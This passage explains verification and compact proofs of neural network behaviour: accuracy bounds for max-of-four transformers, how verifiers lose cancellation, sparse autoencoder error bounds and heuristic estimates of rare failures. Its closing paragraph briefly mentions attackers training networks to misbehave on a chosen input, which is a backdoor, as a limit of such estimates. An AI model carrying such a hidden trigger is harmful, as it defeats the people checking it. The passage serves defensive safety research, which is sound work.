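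### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four input tokens. Each token is a whole number from 0 to 63. The networks have one layer, with a single attention head that moves information between positions in the input, and no ReLU neurons. They represent the 64 tokens in 32 dimensions, so the token directions can't all be at right angles to each other. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

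All the trained networks use the same method. The last position gives each of the four tokens a score. Softmax exponentiates these scores and scales them into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head adds up the tokens' contributions to the output in proportion to these weights. The score rises by about 1.2 for each step up in a token's value, so a token gets about 3.4 times the weight of a token one step lower in value. The head then copies what it attends to, with each token raising the output score for its own number by about 22 more, on average, than for any other number. A direct path from the last token to the output, which bypasses the head, has little effect.

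Each proof consists of a theorem and a program. The theorem states that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the network's weights. Running the program on one network's weights gives a proven lower bound on that network's accuracy. The interpretation guides the design of the program, but the theorem doesn't assume that the interpretation is correct. If a network works differently, the program returns a low but still valid bound.

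### What a shorter proof costs

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues designed 101 shorter ones.

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If the network is right whenever the remaining positions all hold copies of a single token, whether the largest token, the last token or one other token from the sequence, it is also right when they hold a mixture. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three distinct tokens. It also assumes the least favourable order of the tokens, which simplifies the calculation but loosens the bound.

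The sub-cubic proofs can't examine every combination of three tokens, so they use the pessimal ablation described earlier, which gives the omitted parts of the network the values that most reduce its accuracy. Removing the small effect of token position on the attention scores left average accuracy at 99.9%, but that average doesn't prove that the omitted parts are harmless on every input. For the direct path, the program finds the largest contribution that any last token could make to each output number, and uses these contributions whichever token is actually last. It counts a sequence as correct only if the network would still be right with these contributions.

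The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, bounding the error in the attention scores with general matrix norms | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Sub-cubic, bounding the error in the direct path with general matrix norms | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

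Guessing at random would give 1.6%, so the bound in the bottom row is vacuous. It certifies only about 57 sequences.

The savings are much larger on longer inputs. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every case would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof established an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the interpretation more closely. But proofs that used more of the interpretation were usually shorter and gave weaker bounds, because the simplifications that shorten a proof also discard details of the network.

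No shortcut worked for the copying step, so every sub-cubic proof computes the full 64 × 64 table of how much each token raises the score of each output number.

### How small errors become vacuous bounds

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, which is close to a simple table in which the score depends only on the size of the token. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the strongest pattern in the product is about 500 times stronger than the next. A short proof can calculate the simple part exactly and bound the rest.

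To do this, they removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices, leaving remainders that looked like random noise. Multiplying the remainders out shows that the resulting error is small, adding at most 1.85 to the difference between any two attention scores for the same last token. But a shorter proof is meant to avoid this full multiplication. The table shows what can be proved with methods that need less computation. The right-hand column divides each bound by 6.9, the typical difference, on the same scale, between the scores of neighbouring numbers.

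| Method | Bound on the error | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply part of the chain and bound how the rest combines with it | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Bound each matrix by the most it can stretch a vector, then multiply | 43 | 6 |
| Bound each matrix entry by entry, one after another | 97 | 14 |
| Bound each matrix by the root of its summed squared entries, then multiply | 2,732 | 400 |

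The tokens span only 63 steps, so an error of 400 steps could reverse any comparison. Even with an error of 14 steps, the proof cannot establish which of two nearby numbers gets more attention. Across all 151 networks, the proved accuracy fell from 67.5% to 31.6% when Gross and colleagues replaced a method like the one in the second row with the entry-by-entry method.

The bounds that take little compute are loose because they assume the worst case, in which the largest error from each matrix points in the direction that the next matrix amplifies most. In the real network the errors are not aligned this way, but a proof has to show this, and the only known way is to multiply the error matrices together. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound, in which case better interpretability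 would not help.

Only part of this noise is cross-talk from superposition. Recognising the largest token requires just one direction in the 32-dimensional space, along which token size increases. The copying step has to distinguish all 64 tokens, and the information for this fills the space, so some of it leaks into the attention scores. This leak is cross-talk between two computations in the same network. But the remainders of the two middle matrices are 32 × 32 tables of weights, and training could leave random-looking weights there even if every token had its own dimension. Gross and colleagues did not train wider networks for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much noise would remain without superposition.

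The copying step involves superposition because it passes 64 tokens through 32 dimensions. By the rank argument from the section on storage, the unwanted responses must have a typical size of at least 0.126 times the wanted ones. The proofs calculate the whole table for this step, so cross-talk makes them longer but costs little accuracy in the bound.

### How verifiers lose cancellation

The same kind of loss occurs in general-purpose verification software, even for a circuit with two neurons. Suppose the circuit detects a feature f, which is 0 or 1, and receives cross-talk g, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The first layer computes

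a = ReLU(2f + g) and b = ReLU(g)

The second layer subtracts b from a and fires if the result exceeds 0.4. If the feature is absent, the two neurons are equal, so the result is 0. If it is present, the result is between 1 and 2. The circuit is always right because the cross-talk in one neuron cancels the cross-talk in the other.

An interval verifier records only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, so when the feature is absent, it allows any difference from −1 to 1, as in the earlier example of two equal neurons.

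A linear-relaxation verifier does better because it tracks how each neuron depends on g. It can't represent the bend in the ReLU exactly, so it encloses the curve in a triangle. For an input between −1 and 1, the output must be at least ReLU(g) and at most (g + 1)/2. At g = 0, each neuron may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The relaxation doesn't require the two neurons to have the same output, so it allows a to be 0.5 while b is 0.

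| Method | Feature absent | Feature present | Proves the circuit correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | 1 to 2 | |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | No |
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | 0 to 3 | No |

With a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the circuit would behave the same and the linear relaxation would prove it correct. But if the second layer also reads ten other pairs of neurons, each of which cancels its own independent cross-talk, the linear bound on the false signal rises from 0.5 to 5.5, while the true value stays 0.

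A verifier can recover the cancellation by splitting into cases. If g is positive, both neurons equal g, and if it is negative, both are 0, so the difference is 0 either way. With eleven independent sources of cross-talk, the verifier must check 2,048 combinations of cases unless it handles each pair of neurons separately.

Verifying the circuit in isolation loses the cancellation in a different way. The contract used so far limits the cross-talk on each readout separately, which here means that the cross-talk on each neuron is between −1 and 1. This allows one neuron to receive 1 while the other receives −1, and the detector would then fire when the feature is absent, so even a perfect verifier would reject the circuit. The contract would have to require that both neurons receive the same cross-talk, or limit the difference between them. That information comes from the rest of the network,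 so whoever writes the contract has to know which cancellations the circuit relies on.

Gross and colleagues use a version of this idea in their sub-cubic proofs. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, where one depends on x and y and the other on y and z. Minimising each term separately is quick, but it lets y take a different value in each. If the second term varies mostly with y, they average it over z, add this average to the first term and minimise the two together. They then bound only the small remainder. This raised the accuracy proved by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation. The method works best when the prover knows which term varies along which axis, which they learned from interpreting the model.

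### Later proofs and the rest of the network

Other researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, such as the rotations of a cube. Earlier studies had disagreed about which algorithm these networks learn. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) converts the competing explanations into proofs of accuracy and finds that its own explanation gives shorter proofs with tighter bounds. Each proof covers a whole network trained on a single task, so it doesn't have to bound cross-talk from unrelated circuits. Gross and colleagues also planned a proof for a transformer with ReLU neurons that performs modular addition, which is another group operation.

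Hadad and colleagues account for the rest of the network directly, using the certificates described earlier, which cover every setting it can reach. Finding a circuit that passes this test took 3 to 90 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, and the circuits were about as large as those found by setting the rest of the network to zero.

They also prove that a certificate survives the addition of more neurons to the circuit if it meets two conditions. It must cover a region of inputs as well as the settings of the rest of the network, and any reachable values for some neurons must form a reachable setting when combined with any reachable values for the others. Superposition makes the second condition hard to meet because, when neurons share a feature, their activations vary together. In the two-neuron circuit with the feature absent, a = 1 and b = 0 are each reachable, but never at the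 same time. A verifier could meet the condition by allowing all combinations, but it would then lose the cancellation that makes the circuit correct.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to language models. They bounded the difference between a layer and the simpler network that researchers use to interpret it, such as a sparse autoencoder. They joined each layer and its replacement into one network that outputs this difference. A verifier computed an upper bound on how large any coordinate of the difference could be over a set of activations, and a search for activations that make the difference large gave a lower bound on the same maximum.

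For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified gap was typically less than 1 per coordinate, about as much as the activations changed when synonyms replaced words in the input. The upper and lower limits on the gap both rose in later layers, so the gap itself widens, and the increase isn't only due to a less precise verifier. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the certified gap reduced that gap by about 90%.

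Limiting the error in each coordinate only weakly limits the error in a readout. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so if every coordinate can be off by 1, a readout along a unit-length direction can be off by up to about 28.

The guarantee also depends on where the set of activations comes from. Passing a whole set of inputs through the earlier layers often gave bounds too loose to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff ran altered versions of a sentence through the model, collected the resulting activations and used the smallest convex set that contains them. They do not prove that activations from other versions stay inside this set. They propose to close this gap by chaining contracts as described earlier, verifying one block of layers at a time and checking that each block's possible outputs fit inside the next block's permitted inputs. So far the permitted sets are too small, for example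 by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. The plan also requires each set to be a box that limits every coordinate separately, so any cancellation that depends on several coordinates moving together would be lost between blocks.

### Estimates in place of bounds

Gross and colleagues suggest that one response to structureless noise may be to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. Much of the work on such estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. This work starts from the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in 2022. Under this principle, an estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone presents an argument that they are connected, and then revises the estimate.

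The four noise matrices show how much this can help. The size of a matrix, measured as the root of its summed squared entries, is a little over 10 for the two outer matrices and a little over 4 for the two middle ones. The product of the four sizes, 1,932, is the source of the vacuous bound of 2,732. If we presume that the signs of the entries in different matrices are unrelated, each of the three multiplications adds up 32 terms that partly cancel, which reduces the expected size by a factor of √32. This gives an estimated size for the product of 1,932 / 32^1.5 ≈ 10.7, and the true value is about 12.

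This estimate needs only the four sizes, so it takes as little computation as the bound that failed. But it can be too low. If the 4,096 entries of the product followed a normal distribution with this overall size, the largest would be about 0.6. The largest is actually just over 1, so a contract that relied on a limit of 0.6 would have a false premise.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a formal argument about it, and returns an estimate. They propose that a good estimator should never be able to predict its own errors. For example, if the argument shows that two features tend to occur together and push a readout the same way, the estimate of cross-talk should include that effect. They develop two stronger versions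 of this principle, but in two estimation problems they find barriers to building an accurate estimator.

A working method exists for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights without running it on any inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network made only of layers like those described at the start.) The method describes the neurons in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages and the second-order ones are the covariances, which measure how much pairs of neurons vary together. Higher orders record departures from a normal distribution. The calculation goes as follows:

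1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which follow a normal distribution.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the cumulants of the outputs with a series and drop the small terms.
4. After the last layer, read off the averages.

Ignoring all cumulants above a chosen order K means assuming that the neurons have no higher-order dependence on one another. This is nearly true in wide random networks, and the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were about 10 to 100 times more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. With two hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times more accurate. With eight, the method at order 4, the highest the team tried, did worse than sampling.

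The covariance between two different neurons is usually about 1/√n in a network of width n, so its higher powers are negligible when the network is wide. But a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink with width, so dropping the terms that contain its higher powers makes the estimate inaccurate. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the method that handles these terms exactly, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

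### Rare failures

A verifier is usually more interested in the probability of failure than in the average output, and sampling estimates small probabilities badly. If a circuit fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs will probably show no failures. Wu and colleagues point out that random training samples may also miss a rare but dangerous event, so the network never learns to avoid it. An estimate calculated from the weights could include the event without any examples of it.

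To test this, they replaced the last ReLU in their random networks with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. They compared the method with sampling that used similar compute, about 5,700 samples. For probabilities of about 2 in a million, the method's typical error was less than 30%, while sampling did worse than guessing zero.

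These accuracy results don't carry over to trained weights. The theorems average the error over random choices of weights, so they don't bound the error for any particular network, even a random one. Wu and colleagues expect that a method for trained networks will need the training history and will have to separate the structure that training created from what is still random. Wu and colleagues also use normally distributed inputs, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of text.

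Cross-talk in trained networks is also less independent than the method assumes. The earlier example of sports reports and contracts shows this, because the type of text determines which sign of overlap is more common. The table compares two estimates with the truth for 100 active features.

| | Typical cross-talk | Share of inputs above 0.5 | Share of inputs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate that treats features as independent | 0.15 | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in a billion |
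| Estimate that includes covariances and assumes a normal distribution | 0.52 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 18 |
| True value | 0.52 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 13,000 |

Including the covariances corrects the estimate of the cross-talk's typical size, but the estimate is still wrong for rare, large values. The true cross-talk clusters around 0.5 in sports reports and −0.5 in contracts, and a normal distribution with the same spread puts far too much weight beyond 1. Higher-order cumulants would capture the two clusters, but calculating them requires knowing how groups of four features occur together. With 65,536 features there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such groups.

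In this example the estimate with covariances is too high for large errors, which is safe, but too low for errors above 0.5. The method does not indicate which case applies. For the rotation network from the section on deep circuits, the designers' formula gave a dangerous underestimate, since the measured error grew far beyond what it predicted.

Dependence also matters when combining estimates for several circuits. Shared readouts cause bursts of errors, so multiplying the circuits' failure probabilities isn't valid. Adding them is safe only if each one is a true upper bound, and an estimate may not be.

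Like the high-probability guarantees discussed earlier, an accurate estimate of a failure probability applies only to the stated distribution of inputs, so it can't rule out a failing input that an attacker constructs. An attacker may also choose the weights, for example by training a network to misbehave on one particular input. Wu and colleagues list such networks among their open problems, and think an estimator would probably need information about how the attacker chose the weights.
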